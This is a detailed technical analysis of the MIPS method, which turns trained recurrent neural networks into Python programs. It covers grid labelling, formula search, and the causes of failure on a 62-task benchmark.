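If the first pair of areas doesn't lead to a cell of the right size, MIPS runs Euclid's algorithm until one of the two areas is 0. It drops the displacement with zero area and continues with the rest of the list. Michaud and colleagues justify this by noting that the dropped displacement is a linear combination of the shared sides. This justification is incomplete, because the combination may have fractional coefficients. For example, if the displacements are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), with (0, 2) as the shared side, both areas are 2. One subtraction gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0,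 1), which has area 0. Dropping it leaves (1, 0) and (0, 2), with a cell of area 2, although the original three displacements generate the square grid with cells of area 1.

The algorithm can detect this problem because the correct area of the cell is already known. Starting with (1, 0) as the shared side avoids the problem, and a long list of hidden states will usually include another displacement that corrects it.

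### Why the programs contain numbers like 99

The same grid can be labeled in different ways. In the one-dimensional example, b could be 1.7 instead of 0.2, which would make the labels 0, 1, 3 and 4. The direction in which the labels increase is also arbitrary. With A = −1.5 and b = 9.2, the same four states get the labels 5, 4, 2 and 1.

Infinitely many pairs of steps generate the same two-dimensional grid. If u and v generate a grid, then so do u and u + v. For example, the point 2u + 3v is also −u + 3(u + v). The new steps can be any whole-number combinations of the old ones, provided that the matrix of multipliers has determinant 1 or −1. The absolute value of the determinant is the factor by which the cell's area changes. The steps u and 2v have determinant 2, so their cell is twice as large and they miss half of the points. A determinant of −1 keeps the cell's area but reverses its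 orientation, as when one label counts down instead of up.

MIPS therefore can't be expected to find the labels that a programmer would choose. Michaud and colleagues count a grid as correct if the labels are whole numbers and the cell has the right volume. The arbitrary choices show up later in the programs. Here is the one for Current_Number, which only has to repeat its input:

```
start:  a = 99
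loop:   a ← −x + 99
        y = −a + 99
```

The label counts down, so the variable holds 99 minus the input and the output line has to undo this. The starting value is the label of the all-zero hidden state with which every network begins. Other programs contain similar offsets:

| Program | Variable | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum_Last2 | a | current input + previous input |
| Sum_Last2 | b | 99 − current input |
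| Sum_Last3 | b | 198 − (current input + previous input) |
| Sum_All | a | 884 − running total |
| Diff_Last2 | a | 199 + (current input − previous input) |
| Diff_Last2 | b | 100 + previous input |

Every constant in the table makes its variable's smallest value 0, if the inputs run from 0 to 99 in the summing tasks and from −100 to 99 in Diff_Last2. MIPS probably sets each label's zero point at the lowest value in the data, although neither version of the paper states this rule. The 884 fits this explanation if it was the largest running total in the data. Ten inputs could add up to 990, but only about one in a million random sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 99 reaches 884.

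The Sum_Last2 program also shows a change of steps. A programmer would probably store the current and previous inputs, but MIPS stored their sum and, apart from the constant 99, the negative of the current input. The matrix for this change is [1 1; −1 0], which has determinant 1, so both pairs of variables describe the same grid.

The starting state can lie off the grid. Suppose a network updates its first number by h1 ← h2 + 5.3 and stores the new input in h2. After the first step, h1 is always a whole number plus 5.3, but it starts at 0, so its starting label would be −5.3, which MIPS has to round. The rounding does no harm because the next update ignores the old h1. This may be why the two published listings of the tangled Sum_Last5 program begin with slightly different values.

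### Choosing a grid when the states are noisy

Trained networks don't put their hidden states exactly on grid points, and Euclid's algorithm has no tolerance for error. Suppose that two distances are 6.01 and 4.49 when they should be 6 and 4.5:

```
6.01 = 1 × 4.49 + 1.52
4.49 = 3 × 1.52 − 0.07
```

If run to the end, the algorithm would return 0.01, which is useless as a spacing, so MIPS stops when the size of the remainder falls below a threshold, ε_gcd. With a threshold of 0.1, it would stop at the second line and return 1.52. The algorithm keeps going on remainders that are only noise if the threshold is too small, and can stop too early if the threshold is larger than the true spacing.

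Errors also build up with each division. To limit the number of divisions, MIPS uses only hidden states from a small region that contains p% of the data. The drawback is that a slightly wrong spacing causes larger errors for states further from the origin. With a spacing of 1.52 instead of 1.5, a state 40 steps from the origin would be labeled 39, because 60 / 1.52 is about 39.47, which rounds down.

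The best values of ε_gcd and p depend on the network, so MIPS tries many combinations, with ε_gcd from 0.001 to 1 and p from 0.1 to 100. Each combination produces a candidate grid. MIPS keeps the grid with the smallest description length, which adds two costs for the hidden states:

```
log(1 + |Z|²)  +  log(1 + ((A Z + b − X) / ε_dl)²)        ε_dl = 0.0001
```

X is the hidden state and Z is its whole-number label. The left term is the cost of large labels, and the right term is the cost of missing the state's actual position. Here are the costs of three grids for the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, with natural logarithms:

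| Spacing | Offset | Labels | Cost of labels | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 17, 32, 62, 77 | 29.5 | 0 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2.3 | 38.5 | 40.8 |

The grid with spacing 0.1 fits perfectly but needs large labels. The grid with spacing 3 has small labels but misses two of the states by 1.5.

The formula also works when no grid fits perfectly. A finer grid always has some point close to a noisy state, so a criterion that only measured misses would favour ever finer grids. Under this formula, making a grid ten times finer makes its labels ten times as large, which adds about 4.6 per state, and its typical miss ten times smaller, which subtracts about 4.6. The two changes cancel until the misses approach 0.0001, and beyond that a finer grid only increases the total. The formula therefore selects the true grid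 if its misses are smaller than about a quarter of its spacing, which is the average miss for a state in a random position.

The best candidate grid may still fit poorly, so the journal version describes a further test. MIPS accepts a grid only if its reconstruction error, scaled so that 0 means a perfect grid and 1 means no structure, is below a threshold. Michaud and colleagues found that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 would give the same results, so most of the networks they tested were clear cases.

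Michaud and colleagues also report that the computation takes little compute, typically only a few GCD calls. This is a little surprising because, as they describe it, MIPS computes the volume of every possible cell. Ten thousand displacements in two dimensions form about 50 million pairs, and 100 displacements in six dimensions form 1.2 billion sets of six. Restricting the data to a small region would help, and the networks with the most integers to store are mostly affine, so MIPS can use an easier method for them.

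### Reading the grid from the weights

When f is affine, or very close to it, MIPS can find the steps of the grid without comparing any hidden states. Michaud and colleagues call this the linear lattice finder. Write f as W h + V x and leave out the bias, which shifts the grid without changing its steps. Starting from zero, the first three hidden states are:

```
h_1 = V x_1
h_2 = W V x_1 + V x_2
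h_3 = W² V x_1 + W V x_2 + V x_3
```

The inputs are whole numbers, so every hidden state is a whole-number combination of V, WV, W²V and so on. These vectors are the candidate steps.

The mixed network for Sum_Last2 from the previous section has W = [−1 1; −1 1] and V = (0, 1). Then WV = (1, 1) and W²V = (0, 0), so an input no longer affects the hidden state two steps later. The grid's steps are (0, 1) and (1, 1). After the inputs 3 and 4, the hidden state is 3 × (1, 1) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 7), so its label is the pair 4 and 3, the current and previous inputs. In a trained network W²V would be close to zero rather than exactly zero, so MIPS ranks the candidate steps by length and keeps as many of the longest as it needs.

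This rule works for a memory, where the unwanted candidates are nearly zero, but it can't be the whole method. In the benchmark's spring task, the hidden state can hold the position and velocity of the mass, with W = [0 1; −1 1] and V = (1, 1). The candidates are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, −1) and so on. The two longest are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on the same line, so they can't generate a two-dimensional grid. MIPS solved this task, so its code presumably either skips candidates that add no new direction or uses the GCD method here.

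Length is also a bad guide to the right step when a network's hidden state grows. For example, a network that reads a binary number from the highest digit down could use h ← 2h + x. Over ten inputs, its candidate steps are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the right one is the shortest. Running the GCD method on the candidates themselves would solve both problems.

### Where the translation breaks

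Once every hidden state has a label, MIPS can build the lookup tables. Each step of each sequence gives one row for f, with the old label, the input and the new label, and one row for g, with a label and an output. The inputs 3 and 4 give these rows for Sum_Last2, with the labels that the published program uses:

| Old label (a, b) | Input | New label (a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 99) | 3 | (3, 96) | 3 |
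| (3, 96) | 4 | (7, 95) | 7 |

The labels limit how good the tables can be. For bits, MIPS assumes that the number of clusters is a power of two, but a task doesn't always need that many states. To decide whether the last three bits alternate, a machine only needs to track the last bit and whether the current alternating run has a length of one, two, or at least three, which makes six states. A network could still have eight clusters if it stored all of the last three bits, but training doesn't force it to.

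For integers, a single matrix A has to fit the whole grid. This may not be possible for a network with ReLU units, because its response can have different slopes above and below zero. Suppose a hidden number represents the integers from −20 to 20, with a spacing of 1 above zero and 1.1 below. With a single spacing of 1.05, every state within 10 steps of zero gets the right label, but the state 11 steps above zero is labeled 10 and the state 11 steps below is labeled −12.

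A person could probably still guess the rule from an almost correct table like this one, but MIPS can't, because its search for nonlinear formulas accepts only formulas that match every row it checks. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failure on Diff_Abs_Values (the difference between the absolute values of the last two inputs) to a few wrong integers of this kind. They suggest extracting the rule from data with a smaller range of values and then generalizing it, which would work in the example above because the labels near zero are all correct.

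If the hidden states form neither clusters nor a grid, no choice of threshold or region helps. Some networks store a quantity that varies continuously, as Michaud and colleagues concluded from the tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far. Rounding such a state to the nearest label discards information the network uses later, so no table of bits or integers can reliably reproduce its behaviour.

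## From lookup tables to Python formulas

In its last step, MIPS replaces the lookup tables for f and g with formulas, one for each variable. Michaud and colleagues use Boolean regression when the variables are bits, linear regression when whole numbers follow a linear rule, and a brute-force search for everything else.

In the binary adder, a hidden state is a pair of bits, the last output digit `a` and the carry `b`, and the inputs are `c` and `d`. The table for f has 16 rows, but the old digit has no effect on what happens next, so these eight hold all the information:

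| b | c | d | Next a (digit) | Next b (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table for g has four rows, and the output equals `a` in all of them.

### Formulas for bits

Boolean regression starts with a formula that exists for every table of bits, the disjunctive normal form. It has one bracket for each row whose result is 1, and `or` between the brackets. Four rows of the adder's table have a carry of 1:

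```
(not b and c and d) or (b and not c and d) or (b and c and not d) or (b and c and d)
```

Each bracket is true only on its own row, so the formula must be correct. But it can be very long, because a table with n input bits has 2^n rows.

MIPS then checks whether the function is symmetric, meaning that the order of its inputs doesn't matter. If it is, its result depends only on how many inputs are 1, so MIPS can write it in terms of their sum. The adder's carry is 0 when b + c + d is 0 or 1, and 1 when the sum is 2 or 3, which gives `b+c+d>1`. MIPS keeps the shortest correct formula, in this case the 7-character one instead of the 84-character one.

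The published programs show two details that Michaud and colleagues don't describe. MIPS must discard irrelevant inputs before it tests for symmetry, since the carry is not symmetric in all four of `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. It must also try XOR as a separate form, because the program computes the digit as `b ^ c ^ d`, while the formula in terms of the sum would be `b+c+d==1 or b+c+d==3`. MIPS doesn't seem to try the opposite of XOR. Its program for the parity of the zeros seen so far (Parity_Zeros) has the rule `a+b==0 or a+b==2`, which a programmer would write as `a == b`.

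### The loop around the formulas

The formulas go into a fixed Python template. This is the version for two input strings and two variables:

```
def f(s, t):
    a = ...; b = ...          # label of the starting hidden state
    ys = []
    for i in range(10):       # length of the sequences
        c = s[i]; d = t[i]    # inputs
        next_a = ...          # formulas for f
        next_b = ...
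        a = next_a; b = next_b
        y = ...               # formula for g
        ys.append(y)
    return ys
```

For the adder, both variables start at 0, and the three formulas are `b ^ c ^ d`, `b+c+d>1` and `a`. Storing the new values in `next_a` and `next_b` ensures that every formula uses the old values. This matters in the program for the parity of the last two bits (Parity_Last2), which sets `next_a = c` and `next_b = a ^ c`. If the program overwrote `a` first, the second formula would compute `c ^ c`, which is always 0.

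Michaud and colleagues supplied the template rather than extracting it from the network, and it fixes the loop at 10 or 20 iterations. The adder's program ignores any bits after the tenth and raises an error on strings shorter than 10 bits. Replacing the 10 with `len(s)` would remove the limit.

### A correct program that is hard to read

The networks for bitwise OR and bitwise AND have the same size and the same loss, but MIPS turned them into very different programs. The OR program has a single variable and the rule `b+c>0`, where `b` and `c` are the inputs. The AND program, whose inputs are `c` and `d`, has two variables. Its rule for `a` is a disjunctive normal form with six brackets, the first of which is `not a and not b and c and d`. With each bracket shortened to the row that it covers, the program is:

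```
a ← 1 if (a, b, c, d) is 0011, 0101, 0110, 0111, 1011 or 1111, otherwise 0
b ← c+d==0 or c+d==2
y = a+b>1
```

Checking the three possible cases shows that this program is correct. If both inputs are 1, one of the brackets is true regardless of the old values of `a` and `b`, so both variables become 1 and the output is 1. If both inputs are 0, no bracket is true, so `a` becomes 0 and the output is 0. If the inputs differ, `b` becomes 0, so the output is 0 regardless of `a`.

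In the last case, however, the new value of `a` depends on the step before:

| State (a, b) | When the program is in it |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | at the start, or after two 0s |
| (1, 1) | after two 1s |
| (1, 0) | after different inputs that followed state (0, 1) |
| (0, 0) | after different inputs that followed any other state |

The last two states serve the same purpose. The program probably has both because the network has a single hidden number and an affine update function. The hidden states should then fall into three groups, for c + d = 0, 1 and 2, but MIPS requires the number of groups to be a power of two. With four labels for three groups, it had to split one group, and a faint trace of the previous hidden state may have determined where. In the OR program, two groups were enough because c + d = 1 and c + d = 2 give the same output.

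Any labelling would have led to a long rule, because some bit has to tell the last two states apart, and the rule for that bit is always 1 on at least six of the 16 rows and never symmetric. To avoid this, MIPS would have to merge the two states first. The program could then be as short as the one for OR.

A second long rule comes from the task Bit_Dot_Prod_Mod2, which multiplies pairs of bits and outputs the parity of the products so far. The rule for its one variable, `a`, has four brackets, which cover the rows where `a`, `b` and `c` are 011, 100, 101 and 110. A programmer would write `a ^ (b and c)`. This function isn't symmetric, because `a` plays a different role from `b` and `c`, so MIPS had to use the normal form. Standard algorithms for simplifying logic, such as Quine–McCluskey, would cut these four brackets to three, and the six in the AND program to three. They wouldn't find the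 XOR.

### Formulas for whole numbers

If a table of whole numbers follows a linear rule, MIPS fits the rule by ordinary linear regression, rounds the coefficients to whole numbers and drops the terms whose coefficients are zero. In the program for the sum of the last two inputs (Sum_Last2), the new value of `a` could depend on `a`, `b`, the input `x` and a constant. The fit gives coefficients very close to 0, −1, 1 and 99, so the formula is `-b+x+99`. Four suitable rows are enough to determine the four coefficients, and the tables have far more.

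Of the 32 published programs, 19 have only linear formulas, nine have Boolean ones, and four have at least one formula from the brute-force search. The table in the journal version gives 17, 10 and 5 instead because it lists Bitwise_Not under Boolean regression and Diff_Last2 (the current number minus the previous one) under symbolic regression, although the formulas in both programs are linear.

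Linear formulas can also be hard to read. In the task Newton_Gravity, the input is a force, and gravity subtracts 1 from it at each step. The result is added to the velocity, and the new velocity is added to the position, which is the output. Here is the extracted program:

```
start:  a = 72               b = 513
loop:   a ← a − x + 1        b ← −a + b + x + 71
        y = b − 513
```

Let v be the velocity and p the position. The program is correct if `a` is always 72 − v and `b` is always 513 + p, which a proof by induction can establish. At the start, v and p are both 0, so the claim holds. Suppose that it holds before some step with input x. The task then changes the velocity to v + x − 1 and the position to p + v + x − 1, while the program computes:

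```
new a = (72 − v) − x + 1               = 72 − (v + x − 1)
new b = −(72 − v) + (513 + p) + x + 71 = 513 + (p + v + x − 1)
```

Both results match the claim, so it holds after every step, and the output b − 513 is always the position. On the inputs 3, 0 and 5, the velocity is 2, 1 and 5, `a` is 70, 71 and 67, and the program outputs the positions 2, 3 and 8. The proof covers sequences of any length and inputs of any size, but it does not apply to the network.

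The program for Newton_Spring is harder to recognise. The force in this task is the input minus the position, so the spring pulls the mass back towards 0:

```
start:  a = 64               b = 57
loop:   a ← a + b − x − 57   b ← −a + 121
        y = −a + 64
```

The output line shows that `a` is 64 − p. The new `b` is therefore 121 − (64 − p) = 57 + p, where p is the position before the step, so `b` stores the previous position, q, plus 57. In terms of p and q, the program becomes:

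```
p ← p − q + x        q ← p        y = p
```

This version doesn't store the velocity v, because v is the difference between the last two positions, p − q. In the task's own equations, the new position, p + v + (x − p), simplifies to v + x. The extracted program is equivalent to this shorter rule, but its constants make this hard to see.

These substitutions are mechanical, and MIPS could make them itself. For bits, it already tries every labelling and keeps the one with the shortest program. For whole numbers, it chooses short steps in the grid of hidden states, which don't always lead to short formulas. Searching over different steps and zero points, and again keeping the shortest program, would probably make many of the linear programs easier to read.

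### Brute-force search

When a rule for whole numbers isn't linear, MIPS uses the brute-force solver from AI Feynman, a symbolic regression system that Silviu-Marian Udrescu, Max Tegmark and others developed. The solver tries every formula up to a certain length.

The solver writes formulas in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after the values it applies to and so needs no brackets. For example, |a| − c becomes `aAc-`, where A stands for the absolute value. To evaluate it for a = −3 and c = 2, we read from left to right and keep a list of values. The `a` puts −3 in the list, the `A` replaces it with 3, the `c` adds 2, and the `-` replaces 3 and 2 with their difference, 1.

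Michaud and colleagues list these operators:

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | adds 1 |
| `<` | subtracts 1 |
| `~` | changes the sign |
| `A` | takes the absolute value |
| `D` | gives 1 for 0 and 0 for anything else |
| `H` | not defined in either version of the paper |
| `+` `-` `*` | add, subtract and multiply two numbers |
| `%` | gives the remainder after division |

H is probably the Heaviside step function, which gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones.

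The solver first chooses a template, a string of digits in which 0 stands for a variable or constant, 1 for an operator that takes one number and 2 for an operator that takes two. The template of `aAc-` is 0102. The template 02 is invalid because its operator needs two numbers and has only one. The solver considers templates of up to six symbols, of which 38 are valid. It fills each template with every combination of variables, constants and operators, and accepts a formula if it gives the right value on 100 data points.

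Four of the extracted programs contain formulas that must come from this search:

| Task | Formula in the program | In reverse Polish notation | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abs_Current | `abs(b)` | `bA` | 2 |
| Abs_Diff | `abs(b-a)` | `ba-A` | 4 |
| Previous_Equals_Current | `delta(c-b)` | `cb-D` | 4 |
| Add_Mod_3 (running total modulo 3) | `(b+a)%3` | `ba+3%` | 5 |

These are some of the most readable formulas that MIPS produced. Their one flaw is `delta`, the D operator, which isn't part of Python and needs a separate definition. `c == b` would give the same result. Michaud and colleagues don't say which constants the solver can use, but the constants must include 2, 3 or 4, because building 3 from 1 would make the last formula seven symbols long.

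A check on 100 points can accept a wrong formula or reject a correct one. If the points are a random sample, a formula that is wrong on 1% of the rows has a 37% chance of passing. The mistake would show up only when MIPS tested the finished program, after the search had stopped. If the labels are wrong in 1% of the rows, the search has a 63% chance of rejecting the correct formula. Wrong labels affect linear regression less, because a few wrong rows among thousands would hardly move the coefficients, and rounding would remove the difference.

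If no formula passes within the computing budget, the solver returns the formula `a`. MIPS can then still write a program that runs, but its outputs will be wrong.

### What six symbols leave out

The limit of six symbols excludes some simple rules. Adding in base 3 works like adding in base 2, with a remainder after division by 3 and a carry when the sum is more than 2. Another benchmark task, Min_Seen, asks for the smallest number so far, so its update takes the minimum of the stored number `a` and the input `x`. Here are the shortest forms that the operators seem to allow, if H is a step function that gives 0 for 0:

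| Rule | In reverse Polish notation | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| `(b+c+d)%3`, the digit in base 3 | `bc+d+3%` | 7 |
| `b+c+d>2`, the carry in base 3 | `bc+d+2-H` | 8 |
| `min(a,x)` | `aax-ax-H*-` | 10 |

The formula for the minimum computes a − (a − x) · H(a − x), which subtracts the difference only when `a` is larger than `x`. There may be a shorter one, but a six-symbol formula can have at most three variables or constants, and one with three has room for only one operator such as H or A.

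MIPS failed on Min_Seen, Max_Seen and addition in bases 3 to 7. Michaud and colleagues don't connect these failures to the limit, and the symbol counts here are inferred from their description of the search. The evidence is strongest for Min_Seen. Its network has one hidden number, an affine g and a loss of exactly 0. Every output is therefore a whole number and an affine function of the hidden number, so the hidden states must be evenly spaced. Finding their grid and building a correct table should be easy, so the formula search is the likely obstacle.

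The case is weaker for the base-3 task. Its network also has a loss of 0, but it has two hidden numbers, and an exact output doesn't guarantee that both of them lie on a grid. MIPS could also choose different labels. If it stored the sum b + c + d instead of the digit, the rule for the sum would be linear, but the rule for the carry would still be longer than the limit.

The limit doesn't explain every failure in arithmetic. The running totals modulo 3 and modulo 4 both need only five symbols, but MIPS solved the task for modulo 3 and failed for every modulus from 4 to 8.

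Checking the project's code could confirm or refute this account. Ecosyste.ms lists the *neural-verification* repository as 173 megabytes and written mainly in Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with its results. The most direct test would be to give the solver a perfect table for the minimum of two numbers and see whether it returns the fallback formula.

### Wider searches

Allowing longer formulas is the most obvious remedy, but the number of candidates grows quickly. With five variables and constants to choose from, and the ten operators above, the counts are:

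| Search | Formulas to try |
|---|---|
| up to 6 symbols | 410,155 |
| up to 8 symbols | 61,316,715 |
| up to 10 symbols | 9,986,893,675 |

Raising the limit from six symbols to eight would cover both base-3 rules but take about 150 times as much computation. A limit of ten would be enough for the minimum but take about 24,000 times as much computation as a limit of six.

A better choice of operators would take much less computation. The networks in MIPS are built from ReLU units, but the search has no ReLU operator. With one, written R, the minimum of a and x is a − R(a − x), or `aax-R-`, which has exactly six symbols. Adding R to the list raises the number of formulas of up to six symbols from 410,155 to 616,640, an increase of only 50%. The length of the formula also depends on the labels. If the stored label were 99 minus the minimum, the rule would be a + R(99 − x − a), which takes eight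 symbols. Searching each grid twice, with its labels counting up and then down, would avoid this.

Other methods don't try every formula. In 2022, Aravena, Mulcahy and Petersen, with colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, divided the field into five classes and proposed a way to combine them in one system: recursive problem simplification, neural-guided search, large-scale pre-training, genetic programming and linear models. MIPS already uses a linear model, and the other classes could also help it. Genetic programming repeatedly alters and recombines the best formulas found so far, so it can reach long formulas without going through all the shorter ones. Neural-guided search trains a network to propose promising formulas, and large-scale pre-training trains a network on many known formulas in advance.

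Most of these methods measure how well a formula fits, while the solver in MIPS only accepts or rejects it. Measuring fit would help with imperfect tables, such as the one for Diff_Abs_Values, where a few wrong integers made the search fail. A formula that matched 99% of the rows would score well, and MIPS could then test the whole program to see whether the other 1% were labelling errors.

Language models could also propose formulas. Michaud and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, example inputs and outputs for the same tasks and asked it for a formula and a program. It solved Min_Seen and Max_Seen, probably because it had learned the concept of a minimum in training and didn't have to build one from subtraction and a step function. It solved addition in base 6 but failed in bases 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, even though the same method works in every base.

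The model had to infer the whole algorithm from the examples. This would be easier in MIPS, because the trained network has already split the task into small steps and each table describes only one. MIPS could also check every proposed formula against the full table, so a wrong guess would waste only a little computing time.

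## Which of the 62 tasks were solved, and why the others failed

MIPS extracted a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It solved 19 of the 21 tasks whose outputs are linear in the inputs, but only 13 of the other 41.

### The benchmark

Each task turns one or two lists of whole numbers, 10 or 20 elements long, into a new list. Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and tried to make them diverse but solvable in principle by a recurrent network. They favoured tasks that involve majorities, minimums, maximums and absolute values, because they expected ReLU networks to learn these more easily than other nonlinear functions. MIPS solved two of the eight tasks of this kind, Abs_Current and Abs_Diff.

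Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, since the paper is about extracting algorithms, not learning them. The success rate of 32 out of 62 therefore covers only networks that already worked. Neither version of the paper gives the number of dropped tasks. If 20 were dropped, for example, MIPS solved 39% of all the tasks they tried, not 52%.

A task counts as solved only if the program reaches 100% accuracy. Michaud and colleagues write that many of the failures were very close, but they don't list them.

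The journal version adds that they kept at most six tasks from any group of similar ones. Four such groups fill 24 of the 62 places:

| Group | Solved |
|---|---|
| Sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | 6 of 6 |
| The number from 0 to 5 steps back | 6 of 6 |
| Addition in bases 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 |
| Running total modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 |

MIPS solved either all the tasks in a group or just one, so the benchmark contains far fewer than 62 independent tests. Counting each group as one task, with partial credit, would change the score little, to about 20 out of 42, or 48%.

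In 21 of the solved tasks, every output is a fixed linear combination of the inputs, possibly with a constant added. In Newton_Freebody, for example, the input is a force on a moving body, and the third output is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. Ordinary linear regression from the input list to the output list would find these coefficients without a neural network. MIPS instead produces a short loop, which is easier to read than a table of coefficients. The 13 other successes are better evidence that MIPS can recover an algorithm that simpler methods would miss.

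### Results by type of formula

The journal version also assigns each task to the part of MIPS responsible for it. Counting the results by this assignment gives:

| Part of MIPS | Solved | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 17 of 18 | Sum_All, Sum_Last2 to Sum_Last7, Current_Number, Prev1 to Prev5, Bit_Shift_Right, Newton_Freebody, Newton_Gravity, Newton_Spring | Newton_Magnetic |
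| Boolean regression | 10 of 15 | Binary_Addition, Bitwise_Xor, Bitwise_Or, Bitwise_And, Bitwise_Not, Parity_Last2, Parity_Last3, Parity_All, Parity_Zeros, Bit_Dot_Prod_Mod2 | Parity_Last4, Parity_Bits_Mod2, Alternating_Last3, Alternating_Last4, Evens_Counter |
| Symbolic search | 5 of 27 | Previous_Equals_Current, Diff_Last2, Abs_Diff, Abs_Current, Add_Mod_3 | Base_3_Addition to Base_7_Addition, Add_Mod_4 to Add_Mod_8, Div_3, Div_5, Div_7, Min_Seen, Max_Seen, the three Majority tasks, Diff_Abs_Values, Evens_Detector, Perfect_Square_Detector, Balanced_Parenthesis |
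| Not expected to work | 0 of 2 | none | Bit_Palindrome, Dithering |

A failed task has no program to check, so its assignment reflects what Michaud and colleagues thought the task would need. Some of their choices are odd. For example, Evens_Counter, which counts the even numbers seen so far, appears under Boolean regression although its inputs and outputs are whole numbers.

The shape of the trained network is a less subjective guide, because the search fixes it before extraction begins:

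| Update function f | 1 or 2 hidden numbers | 3 or more hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 13 of 14 solved | 9 of 10 solved |
| With ReLU layers | 10 of 24 solved | 0 of 14 solved |

More hidden numbers did little harm when f was affine, and MIPS extracted programs from such networks with as many as seven. But it never succeeded when f had ReLU layers and the network had more than two hidden numbers. Most interesting tasks would need such a network, so this limit is more serious than you would guess from the overall score.

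### Wrong labels and continuous hidden states

Michaud and colleagues give two main causes of failure. The first is noise and nonlinearity, which led to the few wrong labels in Diff_Abs_Values. With a clean table, the formula search would probably have succeeded, because a program could store |x| in one variable `p` and compute each output as |x| − p, which takes only four symbols. They therefore suggest extracting the rule from a smaller range of values, which has fewer wrong labels.

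Noise in a network's output doesn't predict failure. Eleven of the 30 failed networks have a training loss below 0.00001, or a typical output error of less than 0.005, while five of the solved networks have a loss above 0.01. The loss only measures the output, though, and the hidden states may be less regular. In Diff_Abs_Values, the typical output error is about 0.0025, so the nonlinearity of f seems a more likely cause of the wrong labels than imperfect training.

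The other cause is continuous computation. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures on the three Majority tasks, where the network must output the most frequent number so far, to this cause. They suggest letting the extracted programs use floating-point variables, which can hold decimals.

Majority_0_1, where every input is 0 or 1, doesn't need decimals, because a program only has to keep the lead, meaning the number of ones minus the number of zeros. The network has a single hidden number and an affine g, so the hidden number must be close to one value when the answer is 0 and close to another when the answer is 1. It therefore has to store the size of the lead as small offsets from those two values. The typical output error of 0.09 is consistent with such offsets, though it doesn't prove that they encode the lead.

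A network with two hidden numbers could store the lead and the answer separately. The architecture search ranks a smaller hidden state above a narrower f, so it favours the compressed version. A program with floating-point variables could copy the compressed encoding, but a reader would still have to work out that the decimals stand for a count. Training a slightly larger network might work better for this task.

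Balanced_Parenthesis probably fails for the same reason, although Michaud and colleagues don't mention it. The network has to track how many brackets are open to decide whether the brackets so far are balanced. It also has one hidden number and an affine g, and its typical output error is 0.12.

### Running totals modulo 3 to 8

The running total has the same rule for every modulus m, `(a+x)%m`, and its length doesn't depend on m if the formula search has m available as a constant. MIPS still solved only modulo 3, so the other failures must come from an earlier step or from the constants. These are the networks that MIPS had to work with:

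| Modulus | Solved | Hidden numbers | ReLU units in f | Typical output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 1 | 149 | 0.045 |
| 4 | no | 2 | 33 | 0.017 |
| 5 | no | 3 | 43 | 0.045 |
| 6 | no | 4 | 108 | 0.035 |
| 7 | no | 4 | 199 | 0.028 |
| 8 | no | 67 | 134 | 0.041 |

The network for modulo 3 is the only one with a single hidden number, though it is no more accurate than the others. Its g is affine, so for its outputs to be accurate, the hidden number must take three evenly spaced values, apart from small errors, and these are easy to label. In a network with two hidden numbers, g depends on only one combination of them, so accurate outputs don't constrain the rest of the hidden state in this way. The rest may depend on earlier inputs in a way that forms neither clusters nor a grid.

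The 67 hidden numbers for modulo 8 are probably an accident of the search. If the upward sweep worked as published, it tried only hidden states of size 1, 25, 54 and 88 for networks with one ReLU layer in f. It would have stopped at 54 if any of the five networks of that size had succeeded, so all five must have failed, even though the task needs only eight states. The binary search then settled on 67.

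If the hidden states are the problem, MIPS could avoid it by using the outputs as labels. A program needs only the last output and the new input to compute the next running total, so a table with those two columns would be complete. The same method would work for Min_Seen, Max_Seen and Evens_Counter. It would also be easy to test, because MIPS would only have to check that the same last output and input always lead to the same next output.

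The other possible explanation is a shortage of constants. The search stops at six symbols, and it can make a constant larger by 1 at the cost of one symbol. The formula for modulo 3 has five symbols if 3 is available and six if the solver has to build it from 2:

| Largest constant available | Largest modulus within six symbols |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 |

If 2 was the largest constant, the formula search alone would explain the whole pattern. If the largest was 3 or more, the search could have found a formula for modulo 4, so something else caused that failure. The list of constants is unpublished, and the results fit both explanations equally well. Giving the solver a perfect table for modulo 4 would show which is right.

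### Failures without a published cause

Michaud and colleagues name a cause for four of the 30 failures and mark two more as tasks that they didn't expect MIPS to solve. That leaves 24. The table below groups them by the most likely obstacle, which is an inference from the networks and the published method:

| Likely obstacle | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No formula of six symbols or fewer | Base_3_Addition to Base_7_Addition, Min_Seen, Max_Seen, Div_3, Div_5, Div_7, Perfect_Square_Detector | 11 |
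| Hidden states that are hard to label | Parity_Last4, Alternating_Last3, Alternating_Last4, Balanced_Parenthesis, Evens_Detector, Evens_Counter | 6 |
| Labels or constants | Add_Mod_4 to Add_Mod_8 | 5 |
| Affine networks that should have been easy | Parity_Bits_Mod2, Newton_Magnetic | 2 |

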